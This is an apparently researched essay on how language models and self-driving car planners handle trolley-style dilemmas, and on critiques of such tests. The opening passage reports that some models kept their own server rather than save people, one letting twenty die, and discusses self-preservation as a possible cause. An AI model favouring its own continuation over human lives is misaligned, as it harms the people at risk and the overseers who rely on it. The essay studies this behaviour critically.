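Von was one of the most consistent models and also the worst, since it let twenty people die in all but one version. Jev made the better choice more often, but its decision depended heavily on the version. With five people at risk, Jev's probability of pulling the lever was about 0.7 in one version and 0.4 in another. Repeated runs of each version gave similar numbers, so the difference was not just random variation. But Landes changed both the wording and the order of the consequences, so it isn't clear which mattered.

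Self-preservation could explain these results, but so could a bias against acting, because keeping the server also meant leaving the lever alone. Such a bias can't be the whole explanation for most of the models, because they usually pulled the lever when a stranger was on the side track and five people were at risk. Jev's results don't fit a stable priority for its server. It pushed the server off a footbridge to save five people in 40 of 48 versions, but diverted the trolley into the server to save twenty people in only 32.

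### Do stronger models do better?

Many of these tests used small models or were run with extended reasoning switched off. Wasson and colleagues had to switch it off because they could not read the probabilities after a model had reasoned. Developers have since released stronger models than most of those tested, so the exact percentages may be out of date.

Some evidence suggests that better models give steadier answers. In Elkins and Chun's main audit, Grok 4.1's average swing was 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it. Yang and colleagues found that the larger of two Qwen models was more consistent between text and pictures, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed fairly sensitive to the numbers at stake when shown the scene.

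But neither larger size nor reasoning reliably makes a model's answers stable. Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, had a swing of 0.71, larger than that of one of the four small open models. The companion audit found that reasoning helped other model families less than it helped Grok, and that on some dilemmas it made the answers less stable. In the Reddit study, four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the researchers reorganised the prompt.

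The difficulty of the case may matter more. In the Reddit study, verdicts flipped most often on stories where a model's answers already varied between runs. Verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped in 54% of tests, compared with 9% for verdicts that blamed only the other person. This may be why o3-mini was perfectly steady in the switch case but not in the footbridge case. The switch case is famous, and most people and most models favour the same choice in it, so steady answers there are weak evidence that a model will be steady on harder dilemmas.

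People's verdicts also depend on presentation, as the order effects among professional philosophers showed. Wasson and colleagues consider it an open question whether such effects are larger in models. The comparison with people might make a model's errors less surprising, but it doesn't excuse them. Some of the errors are also different in kind, since the models tended to answer no and the people in Cheung and colleagues' experiments did not.

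### What inconsistent advice does to people

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested whether people ignore ChatGPT's contradictory answers, a few weeks after its release in 2022. They asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, using several wordings and a new conversation each time. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers kept three answers of each kind, enough to show that ChatGPT contradicted itself but not how often.

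Each of 1,851 people in the United States then read one of the six answers and judged either the switch case or the footbridge case. Some read that the answer came from an AI chatbot, and the others that it came from a moral advisor. People who read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to approve of it in both cases, and in the footbridge case the advice reversed the majority's verdict. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference.

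Most participants did not notice how much the advice had affected them. Eighty percent said they would have made the same judgement without it, but the judgements they believed they would have made on their own still leaned towards the advice they had read. Only 67% thought the other participants would have made the same judgement without advice.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people who later correctly identified both the advice and its source. They had planned this restriction, but people who remember advice may also be the ones it influences most. Everyone received advice, so the experiment can't show how far either argument moved people from the view they would have held without advice.

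Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, followed this up in two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions roughly as much as expert advice did, and it also influenced decisions on non-moral questions. It did not affect every decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were among the more resistant.

More consistent advice would not remove the danger, because a consistent default could push millions of people in the same direction. Himmelreich worries that OpenAI's models already have a utilitarian default, since they recommend pulling the lever under many different prompts. Krügel and colleagues recommend that users learn to ask a chatbot for the opposing arguments. This could help against both a consistent default and inconsistent advice that pushes people in different directions depending on how they ask.

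## What does a self-driving car's software decide when it cannot avoid a crash?

In most self-driving cars, a motion planner chooses the path. It isn't given moral questions to answer in words, as the chatbots in these tests were. It can use the same cost function on an empty motorway as in the last second before a collision. How it treats people in a crash therefore depends on penalties that engineers set long before.

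### Scoring a path

A planner that takes account of injuries usually estimates two things for each person on each path: the probability of a collision, p, and the severity of the harm if it happens, H, on a scale from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst possible). Their product is the person's expected harm:

expected harm = p × H

Suppose a car has only two paths left, and both endanger someone. Path A carries a 2% risk of hitting a pedestrian and causing harm of severity 0.8. Path B passes close to a barrier and carries a 5% risk of a crash that would cause each of two passengers harm of severity 0.2.

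| Path | Pedestrian | Each passenger | Total | Highest for any one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.016 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| B | 0 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

A planner that minimises the total picks A, and one that protects the worst-off person picks B. If the car has only one passenger, the total for B falls to 0.010 and both planners pick B. A tester using only the one-passenger version could not tell the planners apart, but adding a second passenger creates a minimal pair that separates them.

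### Five principles in one formula

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, combined several such rules in one planner, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023. The planner generates many candidate paths and estimates the risk to every detected road user on each of them. A neural network supplies the probabilities by predicting where the others will go. The severity comes from a curve fitted to American crash records, which gives the chance of a serious injury for a given change in velocity:

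change in velocity = other party's mass / combined mass × speed of impact

If a 2,000 kg car hits a standing 70 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's velocity changes by 9.7 metres per second and the car's by 0.3. The curve also has separate settings for people inside and outside vehicles. It ignores age and gender. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoided deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

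The planner then gives each path a risk cost:

J = w₁ × Total + w₂ × Inequality + w₃ × Worst harm − w₁ × Responsibility

- **Total** is the sum of everyone's risk, divided by the number of road users.
- **Inequality** is the average difference in risk between two road users.
- **Worst harm** is the greatest severity anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- **Responsibility** takes off part of the risk of people who helped to create the danger.

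The fifth principle is a limit on acceptable risk. As long as some path stays under the limit, the planner also considers comfort and progress. If no path does, or if every path leads to a collision, it ignores comfort and progress and minimises only the risk cost. In an unavoidable crash, the car would still weigh people against one another in the same way, but it would no longer trade their safety for a faster trip.

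As the worked example shows, equal weights don't give the principles equal influence. Total and Inequality together give 0.0160 for path A and 0.0133 for path B, a gap of less than 0.003 in favour of B. If γ is 1, Worst harm gives 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, a gap more than two hundred times as large. Even with γ at 10, the Worst harm gap is about 0.107.

The worst-harm term compares severity, so it does not always protect the person with the highest expected harm. If the passengers on path B instead faced a 1% risk of severity 1.0, their expected harm would still be 0.010 each, but the term would now favour path A, because 0.8 is less than 1.0.

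The planner treats its own car as a single road user, and the severity formula includes masses and speeds but not the number of people on board. So path B would get the same score with one passenger or two, and presumably with none.

Responsibility can also reverse a choice. If the pedestrian had stepped out illegally and the planner discounted their risk by half, 0.016 would count as 0.008. With one passenger, a planner that minimises the total would then pick A instead of B. Geisslinger and colleagues keep the discount below 100%, because at 100% the planner would ignore the risk to the person at fault. But their printed formula divides the total, but not the discount, by the number of road users, so taken literally it could reward the planner for endangering that person even when the discount is well below 100%.

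To assign responsibility, the planner calculates the area each road user could reach without breaking a traffic rule. A collision outside that area counts against that road user. Drivers also always carry a small share of responsibility because their vehicles bring more danger to the road. Geisslinger and colleagues did not settle how large the discounts should be, and they admit that software may not be able to tell a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger.

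### What happened in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner through 2,000 simulated traffic situations from the United States, Europe and China. Some were recordings of real traffic, and others were scenes made by hand to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner with no risk term. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, and pedestrians and cyclists to much less. The researchers left responsibility out of the test because the other vehicles followed fixed routes and never reacted to the car.

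That first test used equal weights. A later online survey asked people to choose between two ways of distributing risk, in which two people faced different probabilities and severities of harm. The answers of 81% of the 247 respondents were consistent with some weighting of the three remaining principles, compared with about 7% for random answers. The average weights were 53% for the total, 35% for the worst harm and 12% for equality, though most respondents were young men and many were German.

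A second simulation tested those weights and each principle alone. Each figure is the total severity of all the crashes in 2,000 situations.

| Planner | Own car | All others | Pedestrians and cyclists among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combined, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
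| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The planner that minimised the worst harm caused more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner did, probably because its rule ignores how likely each harm is. The combined planner did about as well as one that minimised only total risk, so its extra principles made little difference here. There were few crashes, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

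Limiting acceptable risk, which made the planner avoid risky manoeuvres early on, reduced harm more than distributing the risk differently. A limit of one in 100,000 lowered the combined planner's total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, whereas replacing the selfish planner with the combined one had lowered it by only 0.33. A limit ten times stricter gave a higher total, 12.73, perhaps because slowing down is dangerous when the scripted cars behind never brake.

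### Can the principles be combined?

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticized the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), their objection is that some of the principles have lost their original context and may directly oppose each other in certain situations.

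Such a conflict is easy to construct. Suppose path C gives the pedestrian and both passengers an expected harm of 0.020 each. Path C is worse than path B for all three, but it ranks higher under the equality principle because the harms are equal. A weighted sum will usually prevent that result, but only because someone chose the weights, and Geisslinger and colleagues leave that choice to a future social consensus. Using fixed weights also means assuming that each principle matters the same amount in every situation, the kind of assumption Kagan attacked.

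Engineers can also rank the rules instead of adding them up. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) develops this approach for uncertain outcomes. It proves that any path that does better than the chosen one on some rule must do worse on a rule of no lower priority. This makes a decision easier to justify afterwards. But a strict ranking can give extreme results. If protecting the worst-off person ranks above minimising total harm, the car must take path B even with 20 passengers, although the total expected harm is then 0.200 instead of 0.016.

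### Whose risk does the car estimate?

Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that Geisslinger's planner assesses risk only from the car's own perspective. This is unfair about severity, because the planner estimates very different harms for a car and a pedestrian. The objection is stronger for uncertainty. A self-driving car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may predict both vehicles' paths exactly, while the other driver does not know it is there.

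One planner estimates the risk of each possible collision twice, once for the car and once for the other road user. An egoistic version minimises the car's risk, an altruistic version minimises the others' risk, and a collective version minimises the average of the two. The collective version is close to minimising total risk and gives no special protection to whoever is worst off.

Tolksdorf and colleagues tested the three versions in 683 simulated situations at junctions, merges and on a motorway. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one raised the car's own risk score by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the score for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic version had the worst overall result because it put so much risk on the car.

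The car's behaviour also depended on how well other drivers could predict it. In one merge, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers were fairly sure what it would do, and waited for a larger gap when they were not. These results are promising but preliminary, because the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, the other vehicles never reacted, and the percentages refer to risks the planner estimated rather than to injuries.

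### Learning to keep risk down

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Their system, EthicAR, earns its reward for ordinary driving goals such as safety and efficiency. It also has a separate budget for the risk it creates for all road users, with a risk measure adapted from Geisslinger and colleagues. During training, the software maximises

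reward − λ × (expected risk − permitted risk)

The penalty λ rises while the expected risk is over budget. Because dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, training replays them more often than ordinary ones. The trained network picks a target speed and a position across the road, and conventional software turns these into a smooth path.

Li and Okhrin report that EthicAR created less risk than the systems they compared it with and still drove well. Their tests used recordings of real traffic. To predict what pedestrians and cyclists would do, the system used their actual recorded movements with some random noise added, which no real car could do.

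The budget applies to risk added up over time, so it doesn't determine what the car will do in a particular crash. In Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, an engineer can read the weights and work out why the planner chose one path over another. EthicAR's trade-offs are spread across a neural network, so a tester would have to infer them from its behaviour, much as with a language model.

### Staying out of the wrong

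Responsibility-sensitive safety avoids ranking victims altogether. Three researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It is a set of rules meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash, although somebody else may still crash into it. For example, a car following another must keep a distance of at least

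d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as possible, at B, while the car behind accelerates at a for its whole response time ρ and then brakes only moderately, at b. If both cars are travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance is about 23 metres.

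Under other rules, the car must not cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way, and it must be careful where it cannot see far. It must also avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. In the worked example, these rules would determine who was to blame for getting into that position, but not whether path A or path B is better, since each puts somebody at risk.

The rules contain value judgements too. Choosing a larger B means assuming that the car in front can brake harder, which gives more protection but slows traffic. Geisslinger and colleagues use responsibility quite differently. Their planner can give less weight to a person's injury if that person is at fault.

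### What the law forbids

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving concluded in 2017 that a car in an unavoidable accident must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. It also ruled out offsetting victims against one another, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It added that people who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who don't.

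Since 2021, German road traffic law has required a self-driving car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh them by personal features. The European Union's 2022 technical rules for fully automated vehicles contain a similar ban, and also forbid putting the protection of people inside the vehicle above that of people outside it.

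None of this clearly settles the choice between paths A and B. The choice involves no personal features, and a planner that picks A because two passengers outnumber one pedestrian still gives each person equal weight. But if the pedestrian had nothing to do with the danger, the commission's remark about sacrificing uninvolved people seems to count against A. One way to reconcile the ban on offsetting victims with reducing injuries is to say that the programming must lower everyone's risk before anybody knows who the victims will be. This argument is a reasonable defence of a policy for millions of journeys, but it is less convincing as a justification to the pedestrian on path A.

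Geisslinger and colleagues' planner satisfies the ban on using personal features because it never receives them. GPT-4 would violate the ban, since passengers' age and gender affected its choices when Xu and colleagues tested it. A planner that receives no personal features could still treat groups unequally if its cameras detected some groups less reliably than others.

### Language models as drivers

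In some experimental driving systems, a language model describes the road and chooses manoeuvres for a conventional planner to carry out. Waymo's research model EMMA (2024), built on Google's Gemini, generates the car's future positions itself, as text.

Bao, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Probing Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving Behavior*, tested how models choose manoeuvres in everyday traffic. They gave written scenes in English, Chinese and French to three fairly old models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Each scene offered an aggressive, a neutral and a conservative option. The scenes covered four situations, with 1,500 versions of each: merging onto a motorway, letting another car merge, following a cyclist and approaching a pedestrian near a crossing.

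The models sensibly became more cautious in rain, at night and behind a child on a bicycle. They became more aggressive when the passenger was in a hurry, which was one of the strongest influences. The passenger might need a hospital, which is a good reason to make other drivers brake hard, or be late for work, which is not. Because Bao and colleagues put both on a single scale of urgency, their estimates can't show whether the models treated them differently.

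The language of the prompt also affected the models' choices, although it should not. In the merging scenes, switching from English to Chinese raised the probability of the aggressive option by roughly 11 percentage points, and switching to French raised it by roughly 14. For decisions about letting another car merge, the article's text describes Chinese prompts as making the models more cautious than French prompts did, but its table shows the opposite.

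In the pedestrian scenes, GPT-4o and Llama always chose to slow down while still moving forward, and DeepSeek nearly always did, whether the pedestrian was a child or a police officer, standing still or walking towards the crossing, 10 metres away or 100. Bao and colleagues call this cautious, but the models hardly ever chose the most cautious option, which was to slow right down or stop and let the pedestrian cross. German law may require them to ignore who the pedestrian is, but they should still have responded to the distance.

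The study measured average tendencies, much as the Moral Machine did. No model answered the same scene twice or in two languages, so there is no data on how often a model's answer changes with repetition or language. None of the answers controlled a car.

A more basic problem with vision-language models is that their answers may not depend on what the camera shows. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, which tested 12 of these models on 20,498 questions about driving scenes, using clear images, degraded images or no image at all. Even without an image, the models often gave plausible answers by relying on general knowledge and hints in the question. Such a model may give a convincing reason for braking that has nothing to do with the road ahead.

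### The child behind the SUV

On 23 January 2026, an empty self-driving Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary notice from the US transport safety board, the nine-year-old was crossing between junctions in a school zone at about 8:30 in the morning. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into the next street.

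Waymo said the child ran out from behind a tall SUV, directly into the car's path. Cota-Robles (2026) reported in *Child struck by Waymo near elementary school in Santa Monica* that the car braked hard and slowed from 17 to 6 miles per hour before it hit the child. According to Waymo, a human driver would probably have hit the child at a higher speed. Axios reported in *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) that the child stood up and walked to the pavement, and that Waymo later reported minor injuries. Police said the child had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard.

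In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, objects that Waymo's comparison with a human driver starts too late. He doesn't dispute that the car reacted quickly. But Waymo considers only how a human would have reacted once the child was visible, and leaves out how fast a careful person would have been driving before that. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars were nearby, and Koopman argues that a child appearing from between parked cars is normal at school dropoff.

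Waymo's own figures show that the crash could have been unavoidable at 17 miles per hour but avoidable at just under 16. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. As the car slowed from 17 to 6 miles per hour, the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9. If the car had braked equally hard from just under 16 miles per hour, starting at the same distance from the child, it would have stopped in time. This calculation is rough, because a slower car would also have been somewhere else when the child ran out.

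In Waymo's favour, the car was going well below 25 miles per hour, the figure the NTSB gives for the zone. It isn't clear whether the software had slowed down because of the school or hadn't picked up speed after the turn. Koopman sees no reason to assume it slowed for the school, since Waymo would probably have mentioned that. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given the time of day and the children nearby.

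Waymo does not publish its planner's cost function. In a planner like the one by Geisslinger and colleagues, a child hidden behind an SUV would not affect the choice of path, because the formula covers only road users that the car has detected. Once the child came into view, the formula's responsibility term could have given less weight to the child's risk because the child was crossing in the wrong place.

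## Are trolley cases a fair test of autonomous vehicles?

The Santa Monica crash does not look like a trolley case. The car braked for the child, and people have since argued about its speed, not about whether it should have hit somebody else. Critics of trolley cases think that most of the ethics of self-driving cars is like this, and that asking whom a car should kill is a distraction. Whether they are right depends on what someone wants to use a trolley case for:

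- forecasting what a car will do on the road
- choosing a policy for how cars should behave
- finding the moral principle behind a judgement
- checking whether software makes unstable choices

### One decision for every journey

Thomson's bystander decides alone, in a moment, knowing only a few facts. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, argue that programming a car is very different, because engineers, lawyers, regulators and ordinary citizens decide together, long before any crash, and can consider anything they find relevant. Minimising expected deaths also seems more reasonable as an aim for people planning ahead than as a standard for judging a driver who had to react at once.

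In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) replies that a trolley case doesn't have to include everything that matters. If killing someone is worse than letting them die, other considerations may outweigh the difference, but they don't make it irrelevant. Keeling accepts that imagined cases can't provide the whole answer.

Basl and Behrends argue in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that, because driving software relies on machine learning, training it to behave well in one kind of crash may make it worse at ordinary driving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one system learns only from ordinary driving. Every billion miles, it gets into 10 unavoidable crashes in which it must hit either five people or one, and it always hits the five, killing 50. A second system, trained heavily on crash dilemmas, always hits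 the one person, but it drives slightly worse and gets into 60 such crashes over the same distance, killing 60. Someone who wants to save the most lives should choose the first system, even though it fails the five-against-one case every time.

*Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) also objects that trolley cases suit software with explicit rules, while a neural network has no rules that anyone can read. Keeling concedes that this defeats attempts to turn trolley verdicts directly into crash instructions. But he distinguishes a procedure for making decisions from an account of what makes a decision right. A utilitarian, for example, can believe that good results make acts right and still advise people to be kind instead of calculating results. Similarly, designers might use trolley cases to learn what matters morally, even if the car needs a different procedure for making decisions.

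### Who is responsible?

Trolley cases usually leave out who would be to blame. Nyholm and Smids draw on the philosopher Allen Wood, who points out that the law would forbid a real bystander to touch the switch and would hold him criminally responsible for any death he caused. They think Wood goes too far in dismissing trolley cases altogether, but on a real road someone has to be held responsible for a crash.

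*Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) describes how companies responded to three early crashes. Google accepted partial responsibility when one of its cars hit a bus in 2016. Later that year, Tesla denied responsibility when a man died in a car running on Autopilot. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car, and Uber offered her family a settlement. Nyholm also reports Kamm's objection that the people on the tracks are all equally innocent, whereas in traffic one person may have created the danger and may fairly have to bear more of the risk.

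Basl and Behrends reply that nothing prevents a tester from adding these facts to the story. The Moral Machine already included some of them by varying whether pedestrians were crossing legally. But the added facts may reverse the verdict. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that a car should not swerve if that would put others at risk, even if a bystander should turn the trolley, because moral and legal responsibilities are distributed differently on the road. If so, the answer to the trolley case does not automatically apply to the car. The contrast between the two cases would still be informative, since it would suggest that responsibility can outweigh the number of lives.

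### Risk instead of certainty

Nyholm and Smids imagine a truck veering towards a car with five passengers. The car can escape by swerving onto the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. The choice resembles the bystander's switch, except that the car cannot determine how heavy the truck's load is, whether its driver will steer back, how slippery the road is or whether the pedestrian will step aside. Many people might refuse to hit the pedestrian if he were certain to die, but accept a 1% chance of killing him to save five. Nyholm and Smids conclude that reasoning about risk is categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes.

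The transport researcher Noah Goodall, who published a similar critique in the same year, proposed treating the subject as risk management. The software would weigh each possible harm by its probability, in ordinary driving as well as in crashes. Goodall does not think this calculation settles whether it is fair to shift risk from one group of road users to another, especially when nobody has agreed to the shift.

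Keeling's answer is that any such calculation needs a number for how bad each outcome is, and trolley cases help to set it. In the standard theory of decisions under risk, the value of an act is

sum over possible situations of (probability of the situation × moral value of the act's outcome in it)

Trolley cases concern only the moral values. To see how this works, suppose that hitting the truck would certainly kill all five passengers and that swerving would kill the pedestrian with probability q. Suppose also that killing him is k times as bad as letting one passenger die. The car should then swerve if

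k × q < 5

If the pedestrian is certain to die, as in a trolley case, the car should swerve only if the weight k is below 5. If the risk of death is 10%, the limit is 50, and at 1% it is 500. Someone who sets k at 20 would refuse to swerve when the death is certain but would swerve at either lower risk. A single fixed weight can explain the change of mind that Nyholm and Smids describe, so that change doesn't show that risk requires a different kind of moral reasoning.

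Keeling's reply works less well for someone who thinks that no number of lives could justify killing the pedestrian. That makes k infinite, so even a one-in-a-billion risk of killing him would be too much, and nobody could drive. Such a person needs a separate account of acceptable risk, which cases with certain outcomes can't provide. Himmelreich presses this point, quoting the legal scholar Barbara Fried's conclusion that of the principles to come out of the trolley literature, "none can handle the problem of garden-variety risk". Testers can at least add risk to the cases, as Basl and Behrends suggest with a switch that has an 80% chance of diverting the trolley.

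### Could a car ever face the choice?

Himmelreich suspects that two assumptions behind trolley cases conflict in a real car: the crash is unavoidable, and the car still has enough control to determine who is harmed. If the car's systems fail together, it has no control. If they work and a pedestrian steps out, the result depends on speed. A slow car may have time to swerve into a wall, but that would probably only injure its passenger, so the choice would not be between two lives. At high speed, hitting the wall might kill the passenger, but the car may be unable to steer well enough to control who is hit. Himmelreich presents this only as a worry, because it depends on engineering facts he could not settle.

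Rebecca Davnall argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that the best response in all single-vehicle trolley cases is the car's best emergency stop, so the dilemma never really arises. David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, calls the problem a myth in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), because a self-driving car should in theory never get into a crash that it cannot prevent. Twohig's claim is too strong, since no software can stop another driver from running into a stationary car. Davnall's is more plausible, but always braking in lane is also an answer to the trolley case, because it leaves the remaining risk with whoever is ahead.

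Himmelreich rejects the simpler objection that such cases are too rare to matter, because over enough miles rare events will happen. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* gives an example in which people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide and a trolley case occurs every 12 billion miles, which would mean about 1,000 cases a year. That is enough to need an answer, but it is small compared with the roughly one million people killed each year by human driving. The latter figure comes from *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which expresses doubt that a car will ever have to solve a trolley problem.

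Keeling thinks a car could face a trolley case, for instance if a bus swerved into its lane on a narrow bridge. But his main reply is that trolley cases would be relevant even if they never happened. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but the law describes many real gases well.

To show what trolley cases could teach us, Keeling describes a motorcyclist sliding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake, letting the motorcyclist hit and kill the people in the crowd, or accelerate into him, killing him but saving them. Keeling thinks braking is morally permissible. If he is right, avoiding harm, which some researchers have proposed as the main goal for such cars, can't be the only thing that matters.

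That argument is good, but the comparison with gases goes too far. Physicists can find out when the ideal gas law works by measuring real gases, but no measurement can show whether a principle drawn from an idealised case still holds on the road. Kagan's work on the additive fallacy gives a reason to expect that it sometimes won't.

### A duty of care

Manufacturers generally say they are programming cars to be safe, not to solve trolley problems. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), the engineer Chris Gerdes, who worked on the question with Ford, calls this a fair position but thinks it is also fair to ask what the car would do. Even a system like responsibility-sensitive safety, which has no instructions for choosing between victims, will do something in an unavoidable crash.

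Gerdes thinks it is deeply flawed to let a car decide whose life is more valuable. His alternative, based on traffic law and how courts have interpreted it, is that a car owes a duty of care to every road user and may break the traffic code only when necessary to avoid a collision. If a cyclist turns in front of it, the car may cross a double yellow line to avoid him when nothing is coming the other way. If another car is coming, it must stay in its lane, however many people are on each side, and do everything physically possible to avoid the cyclist, because swerving would endanger someone who has obeyed the rules.

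Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* treats this as an excuse for running the cyclist down. That is unfair, since Gerdes requires the car to try to avoid even people who have broken the rules. The article's other two points are better. In nearly a dozen American states, cyclists may ride through a red light after slowing down and checking that it is safe, so the same manoeuvre could breach the duty of care in one state but not in another. A protected cycle lane would also remove the conflict. Wood similarly argues that the real moral question in any trolley case is how anyone allowed the situation to arise. Cities should build the lanes, but cars will still need instructions for streets without them.

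Gerdes's rule avoids putting a value on lives, but it still has consequences in trolley cases, and varying the cases is a good way to find its limits. With one cyclist ahead and five people in the oncoming car, staying in the lane seems clearly right. If those numbers are reversed, the rule still keeps the car in its lane, but more people would object. If the brakes fail while pedestrians are legally crossing both in front of the car and beside it, the rule needs something more to settle the case, because nobody on the road has created the conflict and the car would breach its duty of care whichever way it went.

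### Ordinary driving and politics

Himmelreich would rather study situations like approaching a crossing with a limited view. Human drivers slow down by feel, but engineers have to specify how much a car should slow down, and every car with the same software will do the same at every crossing. Small differences in speed could add up to many deaths or a lot of lost time.

Studies have found that human drivers yield differently depending on a pedestrian's age and race, so copying them is not a safe solution. The law can create bad incentives too. American courts base damages partly on the income a victim's dependants lose, so a manufacturer could reduce its costs by making cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods.

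Turning across oncoming traffic is another of Himmelreich's examples. In *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style ... hellscape*, O'Malley (2026) reports that a Waymo taxi in London left a queue of traffic to turn right on 27 June 2026 and collided with an oncoming motorbike. A useful investigation would determine how large a gap in traffic the software required before turning, which a trolley case cannot test because it contains no gap to judge.

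Nyholm has softened his position since 2016. He now thinks that comparing cars with trolleys is bound to be useful, at least indirectly, because listing the differences helps to identify what matters on the road. Almost any bad analogy could be useful in that way. His recommendation to combine trolley cases with legal reasoning and other methods is more helpful.

Himmelreich's other objection is that trolley cases call for a moral answer when society needs a political one. People disagree deeply about these dilemmas, so he thinks society needs a compromise that citizens with different values can accept. Keeling agrees that the public must accept the rules but denies that this is enough, because there would still be a moral reason to reject an immoral rule the public had chosen. He also notes that laws against theft and murder rest partly on moral arguments and are still widely accepted. Keeling's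 criticism partly assumes that Himmelreich is proposing a formula for combining individual preferences, but Nyholm explains that Himmelreich meant something closer to democratic deliberation. If so, his view is close to Keeling's, because citizens need moral arguments to deliberate.

### Which objections affect which uses?

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each objection damages each use.

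| Objection | Forecasting | Policy | Principles | Stability checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers plan for all driving at once | Serious | Serious | Slight | None |
| The cases leave out responsibility | Partial | Serious | Partial | None |
| The outcomes are certain | Serious | Serious | Partial | Slight |
| Cars rarely or never face the choice | Serious | Partial | Slight | Slight |
| Society needs a political answer | None | Partial | None | None |
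| Everyday driving matters more | Serious | Serious | Slight | Partial |

Trolley cases are worst at predicting what a car will do, because its path depends on what its sensors detect and on how engineers trained its software for other situations. For that, engineers have to run the car's actual software in realistic simulations, and even then the results may not hold for very different scenes.

Trolley cases can raise a policy question without settling it. In 2016 a Mercedes representative, Christoph von Hugo, said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. Surveys had suggested that buyers wanted this, but a public outcry forced him to retract the statement. Mercedes still needed to decide whom its cars should put first, but a policy also has to deal with liability, risk and ordinary traffic, which the standard trolley cases leave out.

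Trolley cases can still help in the search for principles, despite most of the objections. Goodall prefers risk management but uses a trolley-like case in this way. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet, a rule of minimising harm would make it hit the rider with the helmet. Many people would find it unfair to penalise that rider for being careful, which suggests that the rule is incomplete, whether or not such a crash ever happens. A more serious concern is that the judgements may be unreliable. Himmelreich cites Kagan's worry that morally irrelevant details affect intuitions about trolleys, and the order effects among philosophers support it.

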